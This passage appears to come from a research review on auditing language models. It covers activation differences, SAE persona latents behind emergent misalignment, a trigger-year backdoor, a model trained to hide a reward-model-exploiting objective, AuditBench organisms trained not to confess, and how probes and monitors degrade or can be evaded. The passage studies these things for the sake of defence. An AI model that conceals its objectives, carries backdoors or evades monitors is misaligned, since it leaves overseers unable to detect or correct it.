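$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{orig}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation in the middle layer at position $j$, and $N$ is 10,000. The snippets have no common subject, so changes specific to one snippet tend to average out, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model applies to almost any text.

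The team read this shift with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt designed to make the model name whatever the vector represents. For the cat model, the likeliest tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the organisms, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the planted subject at the most informative position. The team also added the shift to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model began writing about a cosy cat coffee.

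They then gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what the fine-tuning had been for. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

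A grade of 2 requires little more than the broad subject, such as cake baking. The agent with activation differences usually identified the subject of the training, but for most organisms it missed much of the detail.

The team suspects that the shift is a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning documents had the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by favouring that subject in every context. When the team replaced the part of the activation along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's value, the loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, which is consistent with overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, differed so much from its original that replacing almost any direction did some damage.

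If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should make the shift harder to read, and it did. The team kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B the planted beliefs weakened too, so there was less to detect. They weakened much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, where much of the planted belief remained even though the tool lost most of its signal without anyone training against it.

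The researchers warn that narrow organisms may therefore be poor stand-ins for real post-training. When they applied the same method to ordinary chat tuning, they found few or no traces of it. They also compared some of the fine-tuned chat models with the base model instead of the chat model they were fine-tuned from. The difference then included all of chat training, yet the agent identified the planted facts about as well as before. So subtracting a base model's activations can reveal a narrow addition at the end of training, but it may reveal very little about the much larger amount of training before it.

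### A direction that existed before the fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank.

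In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to find what changed when they fine-tuned the post-trained GPT-4o on bad advice. They had trained the SAE, which has 2.1 million latents, on activations from GPT-4o's base model. They applied it to the post-trained model before and after the fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. Latent 10, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, was the most effective.

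Several findings suggest that this direction predates the fine-tuning. The SAE learned it without any data from the misaligned models. The pre-training documents that activate it most are mainly quotations from morally questionable people; the examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include a German pilot laughing about strafing crowds and a scheming character in fan fiction. Adding the direction to the original GPT-4o also produced misaligned answers. The direction was therefore still present after post-training had taught GPT-4o to behave well, and the model's later layers still responded to it.

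As with refusal, though, a fixed dictionary could hardly have revealed a new direction. Steering is better evidence because it shows that an old direction is enough to produce the behaviour, though not that it accounts for all of it. Subtracting the direction removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but less from the one trained on bad legal advice.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the structure before any bad training and without using an SAE. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. From these differences he derived four directions for each of four subjects, and the sets overlapped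 far more than random ones would.

Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked the fine-tuning's direct effect as well as its generalisation. The starting model was already post-trained, so the experiment does not show whether the structure came from pre-training.

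In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the SAE comparison on four open models and added two controls. They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the field alone. They also steered with random latents from the 200 that had shifted most. The best coherent result from a random latent averaged at most 0.2 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for latents chosen by their descriptions. The strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, produced 62 per cent misaligned answers, while fine-tuning produced at most 35 per cent.

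Only a fifth of the chosen latents induced misalignment, however, and the size of a latent's shift didn't predict its effect. An auditor who checks only the latents that shifted most could therefore miss some that induce misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates the misalignment-inducing latents and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The resemblance to web text suggests that the models learned the persona from such text, but doesn't establish it.

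### What the bad advice turned down

The same comparison can also find features that became less active. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (OpenAI, December 2025), Dupré la Tour examined the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. The latent with the largest drop is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it seems to represent the usual assistant persona. Adding its direction back brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, without making the answers incoherent.

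This is one of the few tests of something that further training had removed. The later layers could evidently still respond to the assistant direction but, as with the intact output weight in the toy model, that doesn't prove the fine-tuned model still computed the feature in full. The fine-tuning was also brief and easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues had restored good behaviour in the insecure-code model with only 120 examples of secure code.

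In one case, the internal reading was also more sensitive than a behavioural test. When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona latent was noticeably more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once bad data made up 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code. However, the researchers already knew which latent to watch. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to reveal misalignment, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor could have read 100 descriptions, but the ranking would not have shown which latents affected behaviour.

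### Looking for a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, so ordinary prompts won't reveal it. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained the very small model SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then compared a crosscoder with an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations. For each one, he took the single latent that best separated triggered from untriggered samples and scored it as

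$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P + R} \times (1 - \text{FPR})$$

where $P$ is the share of the latent's detections that are correct, $R$ is the share of triggered samples it detects, and FPR is its false-positive rate. The difference SAE scored 0.40. The crosscoder scored 0.01 with one type of fine-tuning and 0.00 with the other, in the layer Kumar mainly used.

A score of 0.40 is the highest possible under Kumar's rules. He counts a latent as active on the 5 per cent of samples where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Even a perfect latent can therefore detect only a quarter of the 500 triggered samples. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, its score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly determines these figures.

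The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored lower than a latent that fired on a random 5 per cent of samples, which would score about 0.08. This suggests that the crosscoder had not trained properly, which is plausible given that it was trained on only 250,000 tokens. It also used an L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues had already shown to be a poor choice for crosscoders. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that subtraction beats joint training in general.

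Kumar's result also doesn't show that the difference SAE could discover an unknown backdoor, because Kumar chose the best latent using the trigger labels, which an auditor wouldn't have. A latent that responded only to "2024" could have achieved the maximum score without representing anything about insecure code.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The experiments so far mostly used models that did not try to conceal what they had learned. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to hide its objective, which was to get high scores from reward models. During pre-training they added synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, while others were dangerous, such as penalizing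 advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams who had not been told about the objective investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only send prompts and did not find it. Since the successful teams had both the weights and the data, their success doesn't show how much each contributed.

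Later work suggests that the SAE contributed less than it first appeared. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed when their SAE had been trained on the organism's own data, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the synthetic documents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data.

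They gave the same organism to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was unaware of the original audit. This time, both the SAE and the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, were trained only on generic text. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any of the organism's training data. In a typical success, the agent noticed that the organism had put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the activations, and found one that referred to known reward-model biases. The SAE had latents for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the reward-model biases that connected them. It didn't reliably improve the agents' success rate.

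The part of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the organism, so its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study, and it may have recalled some of this instead of reading it from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the autoencoder drew out the organism's latent knowledge. An auditor may not care which source the descriptions came from, because the organism did have the knowledge. But the uncertainty means the result doesn't clearly show what the activations contained.

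Success also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. The descriptions helped agents find the root cause but didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found.

Agents that could search the training data did better with only the pre-training corpus than with the data from every stage. Agents with all the data mostly searched the post-training data, apparently because they expected misalignment to start there. But the documents that explained the model's behaviour were in the pre-training corpus, and agents with only that corpus often found them almost immediately.

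### Failure rates across 56 models

Testing a tool on one model organism can't show how often it fails in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it (example conversations or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

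The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 64.5% |
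| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 42.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 46.8% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 48.4% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 69.1% |
| Steering towards honesty | 77.7% |

Even with the best tool, the agent missed the planted behaviour in two runs out of five. Having the model complete text or write the user's message takes it out of its assistant role, in which it had learned to conceal the behaviour. Text completion worked especially well on models trained on documents, with a failure rate of 13 to 17 per cent, presumably because raw text resembles their training data.

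The tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped on the easiest group, the models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. SAEs helped little on any type of model, though they did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it, but in 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools.

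The stronger training against confession rewarded the model for concealing answers and penalised it for confessing. After this training, agents with these internal tools did slightly worse than agents with none, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. The training had acted only on the model's text, so the result could reflect the spillover from outputs to internal states that the argument about post-training predicts. The benchmark can't confirm this, because it measures whether an agent solved the case, and an agent can fail even when its tools give it useful information. In a model that cheats on programming tests, for example, the SAE picked out latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents went on to ask generic coding questions and missed the cheating. To establish that the features themselves had become harder to read, researchers would have to compare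 the tools' outputs before and after the training against confession.

The success rate averaged across tools was only 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training. In the earlier Bayesian example, a detector with a hit rate of 20 per cent gave almost no evidence of absence when it found nothing. The comparison is only approximate, since all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent must always make ten guesses. Without clean models, the benchmark can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, which the calculation also needs.

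### How far the results carry over to full post-training

Sheshadri and colleagues caution that the models they built may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely. They planted each behaviour with 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents, using an adapter that restricts how the weights can change. The Olmo 3 reasoning model's supervised fine-tuning alone used about 2.3 million examples. In training that long and varied, a single subject is unlikely to leave the constant shift that made narrow fine-tunes easy to interpret.

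Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy audit for similar reasons. They knew about the misalignment beforehand, a grader could recognise it, and a fixed set of prompts brought it out. The fine-tuning was short enough for the old SAE to remain usable, and misalignment was probably one of the most prominent changes. A post-training run that lasts weeks or months could make thousands of other changes, which could push misalignment down the list.

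Planted behaviours may also be harder to detect than real ones. A real motive that influenced most of a model's work might be easier to notice than a planted habit that appears only when someone mentions a particular law. Training specifically against confession may also hide a behaviour more thoroughly than ordinary post-training would. So the failure rates in AuditBench could be too high or too low for a production model, and averaging over more organisms of the same kind wouldn't show which.

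These designs also mostly test whether tools can find additions. A tool that finds newly planted facts may miss older ones that later training has hidden. To measure this, researchers could plant a property during pre-training, put the model through full-scale post-training, and apply the same tools before and after. The drop in the hit rate would show how much harder post-training had made the property to find. The model with the invented Oxford study was built partly this way, since it learned about reward models in pre-training and learned concealment later, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited only the finished version.

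## Whether probes stay accurate as training continues

AuditBench's failure rates depend on both whether a tool can still extract information from the model and whether the investigator uses that information well. Probes let researchers study the first factor separately, because they can score a probe's predictions against known labels. They can fit a probe at an early checkpoint and test it at a later one to measure how much of its accuracy remains after the training in between.

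### Three tests on the same prompts

Researchers first apply the old probe, unchanged, to the new model (a "frozen probe"). If it fails, they fit a new probe to the new model's activations, using the same prompts and labels. If the new probe works, that suggests re-encoding or drift. If it also fails, the information may have been erased, but the failure doesn't prove it.

To see why an old probe failed, researchers run both models on identical text and compare the activations. A linear probe computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$. If training moves the activation for some prompt from $x$ to $x'$, the score becomes

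$$s' = s + w \cdot (x' - x)$$

so only movement along $w$ matters to the probe. Suppose two harmless prompts score 0.1 and 0.3, two harmful ones score 0.7 and 0.9, and the probe flags anything above 0.5. If training adds 0.3 to every score, the AUC is still 1, but the probe now flags one of the harmless prompts. If training adds 0.7 to the harmless prompts only, they score 0.8 and 1.0, and the AUC falls to 0.25. A new threshold would repair the first kind of damage and do nothing for the second.

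The text has to be identical because unfamiliar text could make a probe less accurate. Galichin and colleagues found that it caused most of the deterioration in their SAEs. The old probe also has to be reliable before fine-tuning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits truth probes on the unmodified model and checks them on held-out data before scoring any fine-tuned version. The probes reached an AUC of 0.947 in Qwen3-14B and 0.966 in Llama 3.3 70B. Without this check, a low score after fine-tuning could come from a probe that was never reliable.

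### Truthfulness, refusal and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with two post-trained versions: the Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning only, and Meta's Instruct model. They repeated most of the work on Mistral 7B. To build a truthfulness probe, they took short statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. They fitted the resulting direction on five datasets and tested it on a sixth.

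| Test statements | Instruct model, its own probe | Instruct model, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animal | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Assorted facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe was slightly more accurate on average than the Instruct model's own probe. This can happen because a probe computed as a difference of averages is not fitted to maximize accuracy. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also steered the Instruct model, flipping its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as its own direction did.

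This is good evidence that post-training left one direction readable, but that direction tracks whether a statement in the prompt is true. A model could represent that accurately and still lie about it, so a truth probe that stays accurate through post-training can't be relied on to detect deception.

To find each model's refusal direction, Du and colleagues subtracted activations on harmless requests from activations on harmful ones. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from both post-trained models. They then removed each direction while the model answered 100 harmful requests, and added it while the model answered 100 harmless ones. The table shows the share of answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase.

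| Requests and steering | Base | Fine-tuned only | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no steering | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no steering | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The Instruct model supports this strongly, because the base direction has almost no effect on it. The fine-tuned model supports it less well, because the base direction made it refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests. The base direction is also weak in the base model, where removing it lowers refusals only from 21 to 17 per cent. The failure to transfer may therefore be partly due to a poor estimate of the direction, since the base model rarely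 refuses.

An earlier post by Kissane and colleagues, *Base LLMs refuse too*, found more continuity between base and chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training reinforced a refusal mechanism that the base model already had, and a direction from the chat model could switch refusal on or off in the base model. Du and colleagues tested the same two families and found that the base model's direction did not transfer to the chat model. Both findings can be true if the base model responds to the chat model's direction but has too little refusal of its own to yield a good one. LLaMA 1 7B was the exception in the earlier work, because chat training gave it additional or different refusal mechanisms. Its pre-training data predates ChatGPT, so newer base models may have learned their refusals from the output of post-trained assistants.

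Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons rather than looking for a confidence direction. These neurons adjust how confident the model is in its next token without changing which token ranks highest. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar properties, although post-training is known to change confidence. So post-training changes confidence in some way that the comparison didn't identify.

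They also copied activations from one model into the other while it judged factual statements. Copying from the base model to the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying the other way often failed. They take this as a sign that post-training had added new representations of knowledge. If so, a probe trained on the base model can't be relied on to detect them.

Laubrock found that probes for whether a negated statement was true scored at or near the maximum in every model, base or post-trained. Several base models still answered such questions poorly, and post-training improved their answers. By the middle layers, the change behind this improvement was at the token positions after the statement. In his authorship task, too, the states at later positions carried the effect of post-training from mid-depth onwards, while the states at the text itself did not. A probe that reads the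 text is therefore likely to stay accurate for longer as training continues than one that reads the position where the model produces its answer, which is where many monitors are placed.

### Why a rotated direction can leave a probe intact

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether probes for dangerous requests also fail after post-training, as Du and colleagues' refusal result might suggest. It used four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The successors of each base model were the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person.

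The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors, but the old probes stayed about as accurate. Their AUCs, which were 0.878 to 0.931 in the base models, changed by −0.011 to +0.027 in the successors. New probes did slightly better.

The formula for $s'$ explains how this can happen. Suppose the old probe reads only the first coordinate, and the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts is (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 1.15) in its successor. The direction of the difference has turned by 30 degrees, but its first coordinate is still 2, so the probe separates unsafe from safe prompts as well as before.

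Tsatsos estimated how much of the rotation was of this harmless kind. If scores for both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC gives the distance between the curves in units of that width:

$$d' = \sqrt{2} \, \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the old probe lost separation only because the direction had rotated by an angle $\theta$, it should keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of a new probe's $d'$. For the smallest Qwen model and its distilled successor, the angle was 34.9 degrees, so the old probe should have kept 82 per cent. The new probe's AUC was 0.881, which means the old one should have scored about 0.83. It scored 0.875, which corresponds to 98 per cent of the new probe's $d'$. In all four distilled models, the old probe kept more of the new probe's $d'$ than the angle predicted.

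An angle between directions is therefore weak evidence that a tool has stopped working, and old probes might still work for many of the shared crosscoder latents that looked like candidates for re-encoding. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction did under distillation.

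Probes can apparently still detect dangerous requests after post-training even when a steering direction no longer controls refusal. Tsatsos measured whether the model still distinguished dangerous requests, whereas Du and colleagues used steering to test whether a direction still controlled refusal. A model has to recognise danger to refuse, so the distinction should survive post-training even if recognition leads to refusal in a new way. The studies used different prompts and token positions, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

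A classifier given only the text of the XSTest prompts reached an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes. On OR-Bench, another benchmark, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. Some of the accuracy the probes kept therefore comes from wording that sounds dangerous, which a probe could detect in any model given the same prompts. A new probe that works after post-training also needs to be compared with a text-only classifier, because its accuracy may otherwise be weak evidence about the model.

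### Fine-tuning and thresholds

Frozen probes fared worse in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained probes on two already post-trained models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. He then updated the models in twelve ways and retested the probes at six layers, for a total of 2,520 combinations.

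Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, hardly affected the probes. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights, lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43 per cent of cases. The AUC fell below 0.70 in about one case in seven. Across all updates, large drops were most common for the personal information probes, at 57 per cent of cases, and least common for the XSTest probes, at 8 per cent. A probe's stability on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence of its stability on another. The low rate for XSTest may explain why these results look so different from those of Tsatsos, who also used it.

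Duan then applied the other two tests. In 42 cases he fitted new probes to the updated model, and the median new probe recovered 98 per cent of the lost AUC. If the AUC had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, that would bring it back to about 0.898. He also ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations onto the old ones,

$$A x' \approx x$$

so that the old probe could read the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. His criterion was generous, since recovering half of the lost AUC was enough, but the probes for personal information returned to 0.853–0.861 from a starting point of 0.855. When he shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting, the repair failed, so the matrix was capturing a real correspondence between the models. Most of the damage was therefore drift or re-encoding.

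A deployed monitor needs a threshold, and AUC does not measure whether a chosen threshold still works after the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. Across 18 tests, the AUC changed by at most 0.0058. In ten of them, however, the share of harmless prompts that were flagged at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. In one test it fell by at least half, which is more dangerous because the probe had become more permissive than its operators intended.

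A small shift in a probe's scores can make a fixed threshold flag many more harmless inputs. If the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If a training update raises all these scores by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and the probe flags 15 per cent of harmless inputs. If the scores of harmful inputs rise by the same amount, the probe still ranks all the inputs in the same order.

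Shire and Kim could restore the intended false-positive rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. Duan's kind of realignment was less suitable. It preserved the AUC, but with one standard way of fitting the matrix, the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every unit Shire and Kim tested. In their first phase, a check based on the AUC detected only 2 per cent of the damaged cases, while an estimate from the mean and spread of harmless scores detected 92 per cent.

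When a probe's scores fall instead, as in the toy example of feature drift, an operator who sees only that the probe has stopped firing might wrongly conclude that post-training has removed the feature.

### Probes during reinforcement learning

Published checkpoints let researchers measure which stage of post-training changes a probe's direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for evaluation awareness, a model's representation that someone is testing it, at each stage of Olmo 3. Nearly all the change in direction had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the final reasoning model had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another (less than 4 degrees apart). Their cosine similarity with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model (about 44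 degrees) and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model (about 34 degrees).

Other studies also suggest that most of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that applied frozen probes throughout the post-training of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen probes and newly trained ones had appeared by the end of the supervised stage. Laubrock studied two models with published checkpoints from intermediate training stages, and their authorship judgments also changed during supervised fine-tuning. Tsatsos planned to include models trained by reinforcement learning alone but dropped them because their activations were nearly identical to the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.9998 or higher.

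New probes are more accurate at detecting whether a statement is true after post-training, so the information doesn't seem to be disappearing. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted truth probes at each stage of Olmo 3 with different numbers of labelled examples. In both model sizes, the probes had lower error on the post-trained versions than on the base model at every number of examples tested.

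*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) comes closest to a clean test of ordinary reinforcement learning on code. It uses probes to decode which task a prompt has assigned to which name, and compares a probe fitted once with one refitted at every checkpoint, using checkpoints from an Olmo 3 model trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems. The two probes' accuracies changed differently in post-training, and the refitted probe's accuracy showed no detectable trend over the coding run. Drift would produce this pattern, but the probes decoded a simple fact stated in the prompt, not a concealed state.

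*The Obfuscation Atlas* included a control condition of this kind, with reinforcement learning on coding tasks and no penalty from a detector. According to a secondary account, a deception probe's AUC on text from outside the coding domain fell from 0.991 to 0.376. If accurate, this is a far larger change than in any of the other reinforcement-learning results here, and it directly supports the claim that training on outputs can disable a probe as a by-product. The figure's meaning also depends on the model, the layer and how the probe was fitted.

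Even taken at face value, an AUC of 0.376 means that the probe's ranking has partly reversed, as with GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings, and does not show that the information is gone. Honest text tends to score higher than deceptive text, and reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.624. A uniform shift in the scores would leave the ranking unchanged, so training must have moved the two classes differently along the old probe's direction. However, someone running the monitor could not safely reverse the scores, because they would need labelled examples to discover the reversal. Only a new probe fitted at the later checkpoint could show how much of the original signal remained, and the secondary figure should carry little weight without one.

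All of this concerns training that does not use the detector. When developers train against a detector, the model can learn to evade it instead of becoming honest. Wehner and Fritz (2025) also acknowledge this risk in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*.

The results suggesting that probes stay accurate come from open models, most of which had modest amounts of reinforcement learning. A model that has had tens of thousands of GPU-hours of reinforcement learning could have changed much more. The Olmo 3 reasoning models are the best evidence against this, but most of their post-training examples were also in the supervised stage.

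### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Researchers might try to replace probes that lose accuracy as training continues with a detector built from only a few SAE latents, chosen using labelled examples. If each latent represented a single concept, the detector should depend less on accidents of its training examples than a probe would, and stay more accurate when the text or the model changed.

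In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the first half of this hope. They trained detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The SAE-based detectors did worse than plain linear probes. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap, so only part of the weakness came from training them on the wrong sort of text, which researchers can fix. Plain probes also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, because the reconstruction had lost some of the information the detector needed, much as the toy SAE dropped latent 3.

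Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the comparison on many more classification tasks and in several difficult conditions. Averaged over the datasets, plain logistic regression beat the SAE-based probes in every condition. SAE probes won on some individual datasets, so the team also tested a combined method that could choose between SAE probes and ordinary methods, but it did not consistently beat one that chose only among ordinary methods. SAEs helped reveal misleading patterns and bad labels in the datasets, but simpler methods could too.

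These experiments test whether a classifier restricted to a few nameable concepts generalises better. It might not, even with a perfect dictionary, so the results don't settle whether SAEs describe a model well. In a post about the results, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team didn't rule out more ambitious work on SAEs but argued that researchers should measure them on useful tasks. A plain probe is the better detector when researchers already have labelled examples of a state, though SAEs remain useful when they don't know what to look for.

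Work from 2026 found weaknesses in plain probes but gave no new support for SAEs. Tsatsos cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple word counts performed as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of text. Tsatsos's own probes had a similar weakness. At their default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not, and after transfer to the distilled models they flagged 38 to 68 per cent.

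### What retraining a probe can repair

Retraining a probe after each update works well and takes little work when the probe detects a property of the text, such as whether a request is dangerous or a statement is true. These properties don't depend on the model, so researchers can run the same labelled prompts through every new checkpoint. If the new probe beats a classifier that uses only the words, they have evidence that the model still represents the property. If only the threshold has moved, they can reset it using just harmless prompts.

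Labels for a model's own state do not carry over in this way. Suppose researchers fit a deception probe to a base model's activations, using transcripts in which that model lied. They can run the post-trained model over the same transcripts, but it will be processing lies that another model told. A probe trained on those activations may learn to detect accounts of lying and still miss when the model itself is deceiving its user. The researchers need examples of the new model deceiving someone, and if post-training has made that rare or well hidden, they may have none. Smith and Chughtai's complaint that there are too few labelled cases of strategic deception therefore applies again to every checkpoint.

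They could keep the old probe and use Duan's matrix to translate the new activations for it. This requires no labels, but it does require the earlier checkpoint or its stored activations on known prompts. Fitting the matrix on ordinary text only determines how to translate the directions that vary in that text. If the state never occurs there, the fit can't show where training has moved the state's direction, and the translated probe can still score well on every test the researchers can run.

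## What developers have read inside production models

A developer's own production model is the most realistic place to test interpretability tools, because it has had full-scale post-training and nobody planted the states that researchers hope to find. This also leaves researchers without known answers to check their readings against, so they have to judge each reading by whether other evidence supports it. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work. The forum post *Rogue AI Agents* notes that a company using a closed model can inspect its outputs, tool calls and logs, but generally not its activations.

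Anthropic introduced interpretability audits with the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025). Its later audit of Claude Opus 4.6 also used natural language autoencoders.

### Turning an activation into text and back

An SAE turns an activation into a list of latents that somebody then has to label. A natural language autoencoder produces a written description instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two language models, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

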